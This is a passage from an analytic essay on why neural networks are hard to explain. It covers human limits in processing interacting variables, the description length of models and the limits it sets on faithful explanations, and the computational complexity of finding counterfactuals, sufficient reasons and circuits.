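Søgaard grants that the interdependence of a network's parts adds to its complexity, but he thinks size is enough to make a network opaque without it. The comparison suggests that interactions account for much of the opacity, although they, like size, aren't enough by themselves. For example, a bank might reject everyone who ticks an odd number of boxes on a form. The effect of each box depends on all the others, but the rule is still easy to understand because it fits on one line.

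The figure of 1,048,555 is also only an upper limit. A network with a few thousand parameters can't set a million interactions independently, so the interactions must follow some pattern. That pattern may or may not be short enough to write down, depending on its description length.

### How much people can follow

In *How many variables can humans process?*, Halford, Baker and colleagues (2005) measured how many interacting variables a person can deal with at once. They showed bar graphs of invented findings on everyday topics to 30 academic staff and graduate students who had experience with this kind of data, and asked each to complete a verbal description that matched the graphs. A two-way interaction might be that people prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, but more strongly for carrot cake than for chocolate. A three-way interaction might add that this difference depends on whether the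 cake has icing. The researchers kept the amount of text and the number of bars as equal as they could, so that harder problems weren't simply longer.

People were significantly slower and less accurate with four-way interactions than with three-way ones, and they did no better than chance on a five-way interaction. Twenty inputs have 1,048,555 possible interactions, of which only 6,175 involve four inputs or fewer.

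That limit is close to the one for working memory, which *The Magical Mystery Four* puts at three to five meaningful items in young adults. But Halford seems wrong to go much further in the University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005) and conclude that people would be unable to understand a five-dimensional world. Nobody can picture five dimensions, but students calculate distances in them by adding three more squares to Pythagoras's formula. The experiment measured how much people can relate in their heads at once, and mathematics largely lets them avoid doing that.

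Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) tested people on models directly in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*. They recruited 900 people online for six experiments and analysed the responses of the 367 who passed the practice questions and stayed on task. Participants used lists of rules, two to ten lines long, to predict or check recommendations of food or medicine for imaginary aliens, about whom they could have no prior knowledge.

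Each extra line added about a second to the time people took, though the effect was statistically significant in only one of the two settings. Each newly defined concept added about six seconds in both. Neither significantly affected accuracy, perhaps because people were told to put accuracy before speed. If a second per line held up to a million lines, reading them would take under twelve days, which would favour the view that large models are hard to understand only because they are long. However, results from ten lines are weak evidence about a million.

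Accuracy did fall when people had to run models themselves. For *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) recruited 1,000 people and analysed responses from 930. Each participant worked through a decision tree, a logistic regression (a linear model that turns its total into a probability) and a neural network with three nodes in its hidden layer. The models had between two and five inputs. After calculating an output, participants had to say what the model would output if one input changed slightly, without room to redo the calculation. Guessing would have been right half the time on either question.

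| Model | Output correct | "What if" correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

On the "what if" question, participants' answers about the network were statistically indistinguishable from guessing, although it was about as small as networks get and some people spent more than half an hour on it. Slack and colleagues suggest that people may struggle once a model takes more than about 100 operations. The evidence for that number is thin because only the networks took that many, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the number of operations from the effect of being a network. The participants also weren't experts, and inference-opacity depends on what experts can do.

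Newer studies make size look less important. In *Rules or Weights?*, Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) gave 340 people explanations of networks with six inputs, over 27,600 trials. Some explanations listed a weight for each input, and others gave rules in a decision tree. Weights helped most with judging wine, where the inputs contributed roughly in proportion, and rules helped most with judging mushrooms, where they didn't. People found the rules harder to recall than to read. As in the earlier experiments, they also found it harder to say how to change an outcome than to predict one. So a network with six inputs can be easy or hard to understand, depending on the form of the explanation and the question asked.

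In *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving* (2026), 40 people and then another 220 had to work out abstract rules. Their success depended strongly on the rule's complexity, and those who failed often gave the same wrong answer.

The clearest evidence against blaming size comes from *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2026), which reports an experiment with 1,250 people and 25 ways of ranking social media posts. Each person saw a ranked feed with no explanation of the ranking, had some practice, and then predicted which of two new posts would rank higher. People were right 85 per cent of the time when the ranking followed a single familiar concept that they and the algorithm applied in the same way, and 54 per cent of the time otherwise. They did well with a deep-learning model that ranked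 posts by toxicity, but little better than chance with an algorithm that only counted words like "I" and "my".

That comparison is a little unfair to the simple algorithm, because anyone told that it counts pronouns could predict it almost perfectly, whereas telling people the toxicity model's parameters wouldn't help them at all. People can also predict a ranking without understanding it. Popowski and colleagues found that some participants succeeded with a mistaken theory of the ranking, because popular posts tend to score highly on several measures at once. An overseer who relied on such a theory would go wrong as soon as those measures diverged. Still, people can predict much of what a model does without taking in its parameters, if its behaviour matches a concept they already have.

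### Notation, chunks and colleagues

A familiar concept can also help someone work through a model. Psychologists use the word *chunk* for a group of details that a person handles as one item. *How Much Can Your Mind Keep Track Of?* (2005) gives the example of a baker who treats creaming the butter, sugar and egg as a single step. To stop participants from chunking, Halford and colleagues chose unfamiliar problems in which every variable interacted with all the others. Their limit of four variables therefore applies to people working without chunks, which physicists almost never do.

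Chunks can save a lot of work. Suppose twenty yes-or-no inputs fall into four groups of five, and each group affects the output only through one yes-or-no summary, such as "stable income". Each summary needs a table of 32 rows, and a final table of 16 rows combines the four summaries. That makes 144 rows instead of the 1,048,576 in a single table, with no loss of accuracy. But if the effect of an input in the first group depends on the details of the second group, any yes-or-no summary of the second group will leave out something that matters.

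New chunks also take time to learn. Lage and colleagues expected that naming a recurring combination of conditions would help people, but it slowed them down by about 8 seconds in one setting and 13 in the other. Each named concept appeared only twice after its definition, so people had little chance to benefit from learning it, whereas a physics student meets "mass" thousands of times. Someone who studied one bank's model for years might benefit from its concepts in the same way, but the next version of the model could make them useless.

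Changing the notation can remove interactions. In Newton's law of gravity, the extra force from adding a kilogram to one body depends on the other body's mass and the distance between them. Taking logarithms turns the law into log F = log G + log m₁ + log m₂ − 2 log r, in which each quantity contributes independently of the others. The puzzling population formula also becomes easier to understand when rewritten. If we write *x* as sin²θ, each round doubles the angle θ. Ten rounds multiply any small difference in the starting angle by 1,024, which explains why 0.51 and 0.52 end up so far apart. But this substitution doesn't work for most other values of the parameter, such as 3.9, and nobody can count on finding a similar substitution for a network.

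Teamwork similarly requires that people can use each other's results without repeating the work. A thousand clerks can divide up the million-term classifier because each needs to pass on only one number. Physicists at a collider can rely on a colleague's measurement of a particle's energy without redoing her work on the detector. If every part of a model interacted strongly with every other, each team member would need to know what all the others knew, and adding people wouldn't help much. None of these experiments tested teams, or people who had spent years studying one model, so they show how soon one person gets lost but not how much an organised profession could understand.

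### Training-opacity without size

Even a tiny network can be training-opaque, so making models smaller wouldn't solve that problem. Stein and Raidl study a slightly broader condition they call *learning opacity*, in which researchers don't understand how a network's parameters change during training or why training behaves as it does. They compare training to complex natural systems, such as the weather, in which small differences can grow.

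One cause is sensitivity to the initial parameters. Stein and Raidl cite experiments in which two ways of drawing these parameters differed in only one setting, but one network learned its task and the other never settled on a solution. Another cause is sensitivity to the training data and their order. In one experiment they describe, an invisible change to a single training image changed the finished network's answers on 16 of 30 test images.

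Stein and Raidl conclude that learning opacity comes from the structure of training, not from cognitive limits, and that some of it may be irreducible. Their evidence doesn't quite support this, because much of it concerns what researchers can't predict, which depends on the researchers as well as on the training. Some of the research they cite on starting values also led to better ways of choosing those values, which engineers now use routinely.

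Training is also easier to study than the weather, because anyone who has the starting values, the data and their order can run it again with one thing changed. But each rerun takes about as much computation as the original training, and finding out what each of a million examples contributed this way would take a million reruns.

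## How short can a complete explanation of a model be?

A model with twenty inputs can contain over a million interactions, but one line may describe them all if they follow a simple pattern. The *description length* of an object, also called its Kolmogorov complexity after the mathematician who worked on the idea in the 1960s, is the number of bits (0s and 1s) in the shortest program that reproduces it. A program that reproduces a model has to give the model's output for every input, so the model's description length is the length of the shortest completely faithful explanation that a computer could use.

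*Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (Suzuki and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a text that repeats "01" a million times. It is two million digits long, but a program of fewer than a hundred characters can print it. Two million coin tosses almost certainly have no description much shorter than the list of results. People can't always tell the difference by looking. The digits of pi seem as random as coin tosses, but a program of a few hundred characters can print as many as anyone wants.

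The length of an object's shortest description depends a little on the programming language. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) gives the standard proof that the choice of language changes this length by at most a fixed amount, roughly the length of a program that translates one language into the other. A more serious difficulty is that no program can calculate the shortest length in general. Anyone can show that it is at most 5,000 bits by writing a description of that size, but it is usually impossible to prove that no shorter one exists.

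### A theory and a network, in bits

A commenter on an online forum estimated that general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, takes a few thousand bits of Python code to write down. That seems about right. Some 400 characters of Python are enough to calculate the side of Einstein's equations that describes how space and time curve. At eight bits a character, this is about 3,000 bits. But the program relies on a far longer library for its calculus and algebra, and stating the equations is much easier than solving them. A program that simulates two colliding black holes would be much longer, but even one a thousand times longer would be only 3 million bits.

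The reader who objected to the parable about physics and lending spoke of "33 million terms". If a network has 33 million parameters stored at 16 bits each, its file contains 528 million bits. The file describes the network exactly, but a shorter description could do the same. For example, reordering the nodes within a layer, along with their connections, doesn't change any output, so the roughly 8,500 bits needed to specify the order of 1,000 nodes are wasted.

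In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured how much information such a file can hold. They trained small language models on random strings of symbols, which contain no patterns to learn, so a model can only memorise them. They calculated how much a model had memorised by taking the number of bits in its dataset and subtracting the number still needed to write the dataset down with the model's help. This amount rose with the size of the dataset and then levelled off, at about 25 million bits for a model with 6.86 million parameters stored in 16 bits each. On average, the models held 3.51 bits per parameter at this precision and 3.83 when each parameter was stored in 32 bits.

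At 3.6 bits per parameter, the network with 33 million parameters would hold about 119 million bits. That estimate could easily be several times too high or too low. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) describes a similar experiment, in which small models memorised random labels and held only about 0.78 bits per parameter. At that rate, the network would hold about 26 million bits. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) takes a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter from earlier research.

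Capacity is also different from description length. A network with 33 million parameters that only adds two numbers can be described in one line, however much it could have memorised. The estimate may also be too low for a full network, because reproducing every output exactly could require parameter digits that store nothing useful. So 119 million bits is only a rough guess for a network that has used most of its capacity.

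### Reading all of it

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated that English prose contains only about one bit of information per character, because readers can guess most letters from the ones before. At that rate, the network's 119 million bits would fill about 119 million characters of prose, or 20 million words at six characters each, including spaces and punctuation. Suzuki and Wang cite an average reading speed of 238 words a minute for non-fiction. Reading the whole text at that speed would take about 1,400 hours, or 35 weeks of full-time reading.

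Suzuki and Wang use a different calculation and get a higher reading rate, about 4 billion bits for a person reading day and night for a year. At that rate, reading this network would take 260 hours. But their figure assumes a speed of 238 words a minute and about seven bits per character, as in a string of random symbols, and nobody reads random symbols that fast.

People store comparable amounts of information. In *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, Mollica and Piantadosi (2019) estimate that an adult English speaker has learned about 12.5 million bits about the language, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 40.8 million. Nearly all of this is word meanings. They assume 40,000 words and idioms whose meanings vary along 300 dimensions, with one bit per dimension, for a total of 12 million bits. By this estimate, the network would hold about as much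 information as a person would need to learn nine or ten languages. They also cite an older estimate by psychologist Thomas Landauer that human memory holds around a billion bits.

| Object | Bits | Reading time as English prose |
|---|---|---|
| Einstein's equations as code, without the library | about 3,000 | 2 minutes |
| What a speaker knows about English | 12.5 million | 146 hours |
| Network with 33 million parameters, at 3.6 bits each | 119 million | 1,400 hours |
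| The same network's file, at 16 bits per parameter | 528 million | 6,200 hours |
| Human memory, on Landauer's estimate | about 1 billion | 11,700 hours |

So a person could take in the amount of information in this network, but larger models can contain too much. By the same calculation, the parable's lending model would take one person about 6,600 working years to read.

The reader of the smaller network wouldn't necessarily understand it. The calculation assumes that someone has already translated the network into English prose, and nobody knows how to do that. People can also store and use information without being able to explain it. Mollica and Piantadosi attribute only about 700 of the 12.5 million bits to grammar. Every fluent speaker has those 700 bits, but most can't state the rules they follow, and linguists have argued about them for generations.

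### A short recipe with a long result

A network's training program is often very short. Lillicrap and Kording point out in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019) that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. An ordinary course teaches students how such code works. The trained network has millions of parameters, and nobody can explain how it tells a cat from a dog except by pointing to those parameters.

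Lillicrap and Kording think that, at least so far, people can meaningfully understand something only if it has a compact description. They compare tic-tac-toe with Go. There are 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody knows a similarly short list of rules for Go. People have long written instructional books about it, but any small number of rules leaves out a lot that would improve a player's game.

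How good a short explanation can be depends on how quickly the value of each additional rule falls. Suppose that playing a game perfectly takes a million rules, and that the tenth most useful rule is worth a tenth as much as the most useful one, the hundredth a hundredth as much, and so on. The first 10 rules would then provide 20 per cent of the total value, the first 1,000 would provide 52 per cent, and the first 100,000 only 84 per cent. If each rule instead supplied half of the value still missing, ten rules would provide 99.9 per cent. A short explanation would be nearly as good as a complete one in the second case and poor in the first, although it would not be completely faithful in either.

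Go does have a short description in the technical sense, however, because a program can contain just the rules and an instruction to try every possible continuation and choose the best. The program would fit on a few pages and, given unlimited time, play perfectly. In practice it would never finish its first move, because there are more than 10 to the power of 10⁴⁸ possible games. Lillicrap and Kording avoid this objection by asking for a compact way to value a position *instantaneously*, but then Go is difficult because of computing time, not description length.

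The same is true of some networks. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go better than any human by playing only against itself. Its network had tens of millions of parameters, but engineers could have reproduced it from the training program alone if they had fixed every random choice in advance. If that program were a thousand lines of forty characters each, it would be only 320,000 bits long. In principle, the program is a completely faithful explanation of the network, but it is almost useless to someone who wants to know why the network made a particular move.

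Lillicrap and Kording have a better case when a network's knowledge comes from the world. In their example, adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that they are red in a famous song. No one could calculate these facts from a short list of principles, and people know similar facts about tens of thousands of kinds of object. A language model's training data usually can't serve as the short description either, because it is larger than the model. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters that takes up about 32 gigabytes, while its training text takes up about 7,000 gigabytes.

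*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites an estimate that a model would need about a trillion parameters to memorise every fact in Wikidata, a free online database. A complete explanation of such a model would have to include all those facts in some form, so it would be far too long for anyone to read.

But people have no difficulty understanding the facts about balloons. An encyclopaedia contains many facts that nobody could derive from one another, and a reader can look up any of them without knowing the rest. The network is harder to understand because its facts have no separate entries and may share the same parameters. The difficulty comes from how the network stores its knowledge rather than how much it stores.

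Some of Lillicrap and Kording's evidence suggests the same thing. They report that researchers had not easily compressed networks for recognising photographs below about 100,000 parameters. At 3.6 bits each, this is 360,000 bits, or 60,000 words of prose, the length of a short novel that takes about four hours to read. Yet they stress that people can't meaningfully understand the compressed networks.

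They conclude that researchers should concentrate on how networks learn, and they doubt that a compact mid-level summary, like the temperature of a gas, could work for complicated tasks. Knowing the training program lets engineers build and improve networks, but it helps an overseer much less, because the same program can produce a fair or an unfair lending model, depending on the data.

### Every shorter explanation is wrong somewhere

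Rao argues more generally that any explanation with a shorter description than the model must give a different output for at least one input, and calls this the *complexity gap theorem*. Let K(f) be the description length of a model f, meaning the length of the shortest program that computes it. If an explanation g gives the same output as f for every input, then the shortest program for g also computes f, so K(g) can't be smaller than K(f).

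The theorem is true for any model, but it is nearly true by definition. K(f) is the length of the shortest program that gets everything right, so any shorter program gets something wrong. The theorem doesn't show that K(f) is large for any particular network, how often a shorter explanation is wrong, or whether the mistakes matter.

Suppose a bank's fraud model flags every Monday withdrawal above $300, except those by 1,000 of the bank's million customers. If the exceptions follow no pattern, a completely faithful explanation has to list them, which takes about 11,400 bits. Without the list, the explanation fits on one line and is wrong about one customer in a thousand. The gap theorem applies equally to this explanation and to one that is wrong half the time, but the bank would treat the two very differently.

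No scientific theory is right in every case. Newton's law of gravity gets Mercury's orbit wrong by about a hundredth of a degree per century, and physicists expect general relativity to fail at the centre of a black hole. Nobody concludes from this that planetary motion can't be explained. If people demand that an explanation of a network be right on every input, they are asking for more than they ask of physics, which partly accounts for the contrast between the two.

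Rao also makes a less trivial argument about approximate explanations. A model that takes twenty yes-or-no inputs and gives a yes-or-no output is a table with 1,048,576 rows and one bit per row, so there are 2^1,048,576 such models. There are only 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^k = 2^(k+1) − 1 programs with at most k bits. This is too few for every table to have a short program, and fewer than one table in a thousand has a program at least eleven bits shorter than the table.

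For almost every table, even a program that is allowed to get a quarter of the rows wrong must be at least 189,000 bits long. If someone chooses a table by tossing a coin for each row, any fixed program will agree with it on about half the rows, and the chance that the program agrees on at least three quarters of them is below 1 in 2^189,000. There are fewer than 2^189,000 programs shorter than 189,000 bits, so for almost every table, all of these programs get more than a quarter of the rows wrong.

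Rao mistakenly states this result for programs almost as long as the whole table. A program could store 60 per cent of the rows and give whichever answer is more common among the others. It would be much shorter than the table and wrong on at most 20 per cent of the rows. The argument works only for programs up to about 18 per cent of the table's length, which is still enough to show that most functions have no short approximation.

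Trained networks, however, have much shorter descriptions than most functions. A network with twenty inputs and 1,000 parameters of 16 bits each has a file of 16,000 bits, less than a sixtieth of the length of the table it replaces. For images of 28 by 28 dots, each black or white, the table would have about 10^236 rows. Any network that fits on a disk is vastly shorter than that, so it belongs to a tiny fraction of all possible functions.

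Training would also fail on a typical table. If the rows are random, those in the training data give no information about the others, and a network that had memorised them would do no better than chance on a new case. A network that does well on new cases must have learned some regularity. In experiments with real text, Morris and colleagues found that models memorised particular passages until they ran out of capacity. When given more data than they had capacity for, they memorised less and relied more on general patterns.

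Rao's results for smooth functions have a similar limitation. A model is smooth if a small change in its inputs can change its output only by a limited amount. We can approximate such a model by dividing each input's range into ten parts and recording one output for each combination in a table. The table needs 1,000 entries for three inputs and 10²⁰ for twenty. Rao infers that models with many inputs are especially hard to explain. But a network with twenty inputs and 1,000 parameters is itself a far shorter description than the table, so we can't infer much from the table's size about how short an explanation of that network could be.

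None of this shows that a network has a description much shorter than its own file. The network's file is more than 100,000 times as long as general relativity, and researchers don't know whether any large language model could be compressed that much. The counting argument can't settle this because it applies to functions chosen at random, which trained networks are not.

### What a good model's explanation must contain

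Suzuki and Wang prove that a model that performs well in a complex environment can't have an explanation that is both short and completely faithful. They use shortness because it is easy to measure, and because an explanation too long for people to read can't help them understand the model.

Their inequality is

E[−log Q(Y|X)] + E[L|e| + 2 log(L|e| + 1)] ≥ E[C(Y|X)] + c

Here X is an input, such as a user's question, Y is a correct output, and E is an average over the cases the model is given. Q(Y|X) is the probability that the model gives output Y for input X. The first term, −log Q(Y|X), is the *log-perplexity*, which is low when the model assigns a high probability to correct outputs. With logarithms to base 2, it is 0 if the model is certain to give the correct output and 1 if the probability is a half.

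In the next term, |e| is the number of characters in a completely faithful explanation of what the model does with the input, and L is the largest number of bits that a character takes up, such as seven for plain English text. The part with the logarithm adds a small number of bits to mark where the explanation ends. On the right, C(Y|X) is the length of the shortest program that produces the correct output from the input. Suzuki and Wang use its average to measure how complex the environment is. The constant c depends on the programming language and on how a computer reads the explanation, but not on the model.

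The proof relies on the explanation being completely faithful, so that a computer can use it to calculate the probability of every possible output. A standard coding method can then use those probabilities to encode the output Y in about −log Q(Y|X) bits, giving likely outputs shorter codes. The explanation and the code for Y together make a program that produces Y from X, so their combined length is at least C(Y|X), the length of the shortest such program.

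Suppose that producing the correct answer to a question takes at least 1,000 bits, and ignore the constant. If the model always gives that answer, the first term is 0 and the explanation needs at least 980 bits. If the model gives it with a probability of only 1 in 2^600, which isn't unusual when an answer can be worded in many ways, the minimum falls to about 380 bits.

Randomness doesn't make the explanation longer. If a user asks for the results of 1,000 coin tosses, producing a particular list takes about 1,000 bits, so the right side of the inequality goes up by 1,000. But even a perfect model gives each list a probability of 1 in 2^1,000, so the left side goes up by 1,000 too. These increases cancel out, and the explanation can be as short as "it tosses a fair coin 1,000 times". The inequality therefore requires a long explanation only when the environment has a complicated pattern,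 not just unpredictable outcomes.

The inequality sets only a low minimum for the length of an explanation, because C(Y|X) can't be much greater than the length of the output. A program can always just contain the output and print it. If a model answers yes or no to a loan application, the output is one bit, so the inequality implies nothing about the explanation's length. If a chatbot gives an answer of 500 words, or 3,000 characters, the minimum is no more than about 3,000 bits, roughly the length of the answer. Suzuki and Wang extend the result to global explanations because these must be at least about as long as any local one, but that only raises the minimum to the length of the longest answer.

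A stronger version treats many questions as a single input. Suppose an examination has a million unrelated questions, each with an answer that takes 20 bits to specify. A model that gets them all right can't have a global explanation much shorter than 20 million bits, because the explanation has to contain all the answers. This makes Lillicrap and Kording's point about balloons precise. But the explanation could be a book of answers, which would be easy to understand page by page even though it was far too long to memorise.

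Suzuki and Wang acknowledge other limits. They consider only completely faithful explanations, and leave to future work how much shorter an explanation could be if it were right 99 per cent of the time. They also ignore how long a computer would take to use the explanation. Finally, they hypothesise that the environments of real models are complex, but don't prove it. Their support is that nobody could generate good text by computer before large language models existed. That is reasonable evidence, but a short program may exist even if people have failed to find it. The digits of pi, for example, look random, though a short program can generate them.

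They recommend basing AI governance on the assumption that explanations will always be incomplete. This seems sensible for a large language model, if only because it contains so many facts. It is less obviously right for a loan-decision model with twenty inputs, which might have a completely faithful explanation that fits on a page.

### Are the valuable abilities the unexplainable ones?

*Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (Cheng, 2026) goes much further, arguing that the abilities that make large language models (LLMs) valuable are exactly the ones that rules can't capture. The main argument compares LLMs with *expert systems*, programs made of if-then rules that engineers wrote, mostly in the 1980s, after interviewing specialists. If someone could fully explain an LLM, Cheng argues, a set of human-readable rules would describe its behaviour on every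 input. Those rules would be equivalent to an expert system. But expert systems are weaker than LLMs, so Cheng concludes that no one could fully explain an LLM.

In this argument, "expert system" means both the systems people have built and any possible set of rules. The systems people have built are weaker than language models, but that doesn't show that every possible set of rules is. By the same reasoning, someone in 1990 could have concluded that no chess program could ever beat the world champion, because every chess program until then had been weaker. A language model is itself a set of rules, since its file and a few pages of code specify exactly which numbers to multiply and add. If Cheng replies that nobody could read so many rules, the claim becomes one about length, which is much the same as Lillicrap and Kording's and no longer shows that the valuable abilities are the unexplainable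 ones.

Cheng's second argument is based on continuity. In an ancient Chinese story, a cook called Ding carves an ox with perfect skill. The best angle for his wrist depends on the gap between the bones, which depends on how deep the blade has gone, which depends on how hard he pushed. Cheng thinks no list of rules, however long, can capture quantities that all depend on one another continuously, because language and mathematics are made of separate symbols.

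Newton's law of gravity is a counterexample, because its formula uses separate symbols to describe quantities that vary continuously and depend on one another. A language model's parameters aren't even continuous, since a number stored in 16 bits can have only 65,536 values. Cheng compares explanation to copying an oil painting in mosaic, where smaller tiles improve the copy but never make it identical. But a network is already like a mosaic with a very large number of tiles.

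A program can contain a complete description of itself, and programmers have written many short programs that print their own code. Cheng also argues that a model couldn't explain itself, on the grounds that Kurt Gödel proved that a sufficiently complex formal system can't fully describe itself from within. But Gödel's theorem is about which statements a formal system can prove, and it doesn't rule out programs that describe themselves.

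Cheng's claim that experts know more than they can put into words is better supported. The idea goes back to the philosopher Michael Polanyi, and the builders of expert systems did find that specialists couldn't state everything they knew. But somebody else may be able to explain a skill that the specialist can't. Cheng also accepts that partial explanations are useful, and thinks researchers should use them to narrow the most dangerous blind spots.

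Some valuable abilities have come from rules that people could read. In 1997, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. It judged positions using rules that engineers and chess masters had largely written by hand, and its designers could explain what each rule was for. But Deep Blue applied them to as many as 200 million positions a second, so nobody could have worked through even one of its moves on paper.

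## How much computation does it take to find an explanation?

A model may have a short explanation that takes too much computation to find. Computer scientists study how the number of steps a method needs grows with the size of the problem. The growth is *polynomial* if the number of steps rises no faster than some fixed power of the size, such as its cube, and *exponential* if each addition to the size multiplies the number of steps, for instance by two. For a model with n = 100 inputs, a computer that takes a billion steps a second would finish a method that needs n³ steps in a thousandth of a second, but would take about 40 trillion years to finish one that needs 2ⁿ steps.

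No realistic amount of computing power closes a gap like that, so the step from polynomial to exponential time is a natural candidate for a difference in kind. But the category alone doesn't determine whether a computation is feasible. An algorithm that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps for n inputs runs in polynomial time but is infeasible. If the number of steps instead doubles with every hundred inputs, the time is exponential, but a model with 1,000 inputs needs only about a thousand steps.

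### P, NP and beyond

The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and NP contains those whose proposed solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, a blog by two computer scientists, gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a list of 300 names means looking up 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows a way to find such a group that is much faster than trying every group of 300. This problem and tens of thousands of others are *NP-complete*, meaning that a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for everything in NP.

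Some problems seem even harder. In a coNP problem, the question is whether something holds in every case. One counterexample shows that the answer is no, but there is no comparable way to show that it is yes. In a Σ₂ᵖ ("sigma-two-P") problem, the question is whether some choice works in every case, and even checking a proposed choice may be infeasible. In a #P ("sharp-P") problem, the task is to count the solutions.

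All of this assumes that P and NP differ, which nobody has proved. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous*, report that most computer scientists believe they do, and that even a proof that P = NP might not supply a method fast enough to use. A related conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, has been proved. Aaronson (2026) recounts in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic and OpenAI released separate proofs of it on the same day in November 2026. The conjecture concerns the permanent, a quantity calculated from a square table of numbers. The proofs show that computing the permanent takes more than a polynomial number of additions and multiplications, but not that the number is exponential.

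### The smallest change that flips a decision

A refused borrower may want to know the fewest things she would have to change to get the loan. Suppose the bank uses a linear model with yes-or-no inputs and approves anyone whose score is at least 0, and hers is −7. Changing four of the inputs would raise her score by 4, 3, 2 and 1 respectively, and changing any other would lower it. The bank can sort these amounts and add them, largest first, until the sum reaches 7. Since 4 + 3 = 7, she needs two changes. Sorting the amounts for 1,000 inputs takes about 10,000 comparisons.

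This works because each change adds the same amount whatever the other answers are. In a neural network, two changes may each do nothing alone but flip the decision together, so the changes can't be ranked in a single list. The obvious alternative is to try every combination. There are about 75 million ways to choose 5 inputs out of 100, and a computer that runs the network a million times a second can try them all in 75 seconds. With 1,000 inputs there are about 8 trillion ways, which take three months. If the borrower might need to change ten of those 1,000 inputs, the search takes more than 8 billion years.

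If the limit is fixed at five changes, the computation grows only as the fifth power of the number of inputs, which is polynomial. It becomes exponential when the number of changes can grow too. Nothing so far shows that the bank has no faster method than trying every combination.

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, prove that no polynomial-time method can explain every network unless P equals NP. This is because networks can carry out logical operations. A typical node adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total, or 0 if the total is negative. Suppose the inputs are all 0 or 1. A node that computes 1 − x turns 1 into 0 and 0 into 1, so it computes "not". If a node adds up n inputs and subtracts n − 1, it outputs 1 only when every input is 1, so it computes "and". An engineer can encode any logical puzzle in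 a network of such nodes, so a method that could explain every network quickly could also solve every such puzzle quickly.

### The same questions for three kinds of model

Barceló and colleagues imagine a journal that lets a model accept or reject papers. An author might ask for the smallest change that would get her paper accepted. She might also ask for the smallest *sufficient reason* for its rejection, meaning the fewest facts about the paper that guarantee rejection whatever else is true of it (for example, that it is over ten pages long and in small type). Or she might ask how many possible papers with certain features the model would accept. They also consider the easier task of checking whether a proposed reason is sufficient.

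They ask these questions about linear models, neural networks, and a generalization of decision trees in which branches can rejoin. All the models take yes-or-no inputs and give a yes-or-no output.

| Question | Tree-like models | Linear models | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change that flips the decision | P | P | NP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | P | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
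| Is this reason sufficient? | P | P | coNP-complete |
| How many inputs get a yes? | Polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

The table partly supports the common belief that networks are harder to explain, since they are never easier than the other models and usually harder. But counting is as hard for a linear model, which adds up its weighted inputs with no interactions between them, as for a network. The task resembles counting the ways to pack a suitcase without exceeding a weight limit, which is hard even though each item's weight is independent of the others. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-complete even for a decision tree, whose decisions a person can trace by hand. If NP-completeness marked a difference in kind between models, decision trees would fall on both sides of it, depending on the question.

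Linear models regain their advantage when an approximate count is enough. A polynomial-time method can get within 1 per cent of the right number for a linear model, or within any smaller margin. Under standard assumptions, no such method exists for networks, because it would have to distinguish a count of zero from a count of one, which amounts to solving the hidden puzzle.

Sampling usually makes this less of a problem for an overseer. A bank can run any model on 10,000 random applicants and estimate the share the model approves to within about one percentage point. Sampling fails when the overseer is worried about a rare case, such as a ruinous loan that the model would make to one applicant in a trillion. Even a sample of a billion would almost certainly contain no such applicant.

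All the hardness results for networks in the table hold even for networks with only a few layers. But using a finer classification and a further unproved assumption, Barceló and colleagues show that, if the parameters don't have too many digits, the smallest change is harder to find in networks with 36 layers than in networks with 6, though it is hard to find in both. They point out that their results concern local explanations and the worst case, and they don't present them as the definitive measure of interpretability.

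### Looking for circuits

The questions so far concern only a model's inputs and output. Researchers also look inside networks for *circuits*, parts that produce a particular behaviour by themselves. A network with 1,000 neurons has about 10³⁰¹ possible subsets of neurons, so trying them all is infeasible. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, work out how much faster than this a search could be.

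The basic problem is to find a circuit of at most a given size that gives the same output as the whole network. This is NP-complete if the outputs must match on one particular input, and Σ₂ᵖ-complete if they must match on all inputs. Two related problems are similarly intractable. One is finding a small set of neurons that changes the output when researchers remove the neurons, fix their values, or overwrite them with their values from another input. The other is finding the neurons that every sufficient circuit must include.

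The computation a problem requires can grow exponentially with just one quantity, in which case the problem is manageable when that quantity is small. Adolfi and colleagues looked for such a quantity, but keeping the network shallow doesn't help, and neither does limiting the number of inputs, the largest parameter or the size of the circuit. Finding the smallest sufficient reason also remains hard in a network with a single hidden layer.

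They also consider five ways of settling for less than the best circuit. A method might guarantee a circuit that is at most a fixed number of neurons too large, or one as close to the smallest as the researcher chooses, with closer results taking more computation. It might always be fast and give wrong answers for only a few networks, be fast and right with high probability, or be always right and usually fast. Under standard assumptions, none of these is possible in general for the basic problem.

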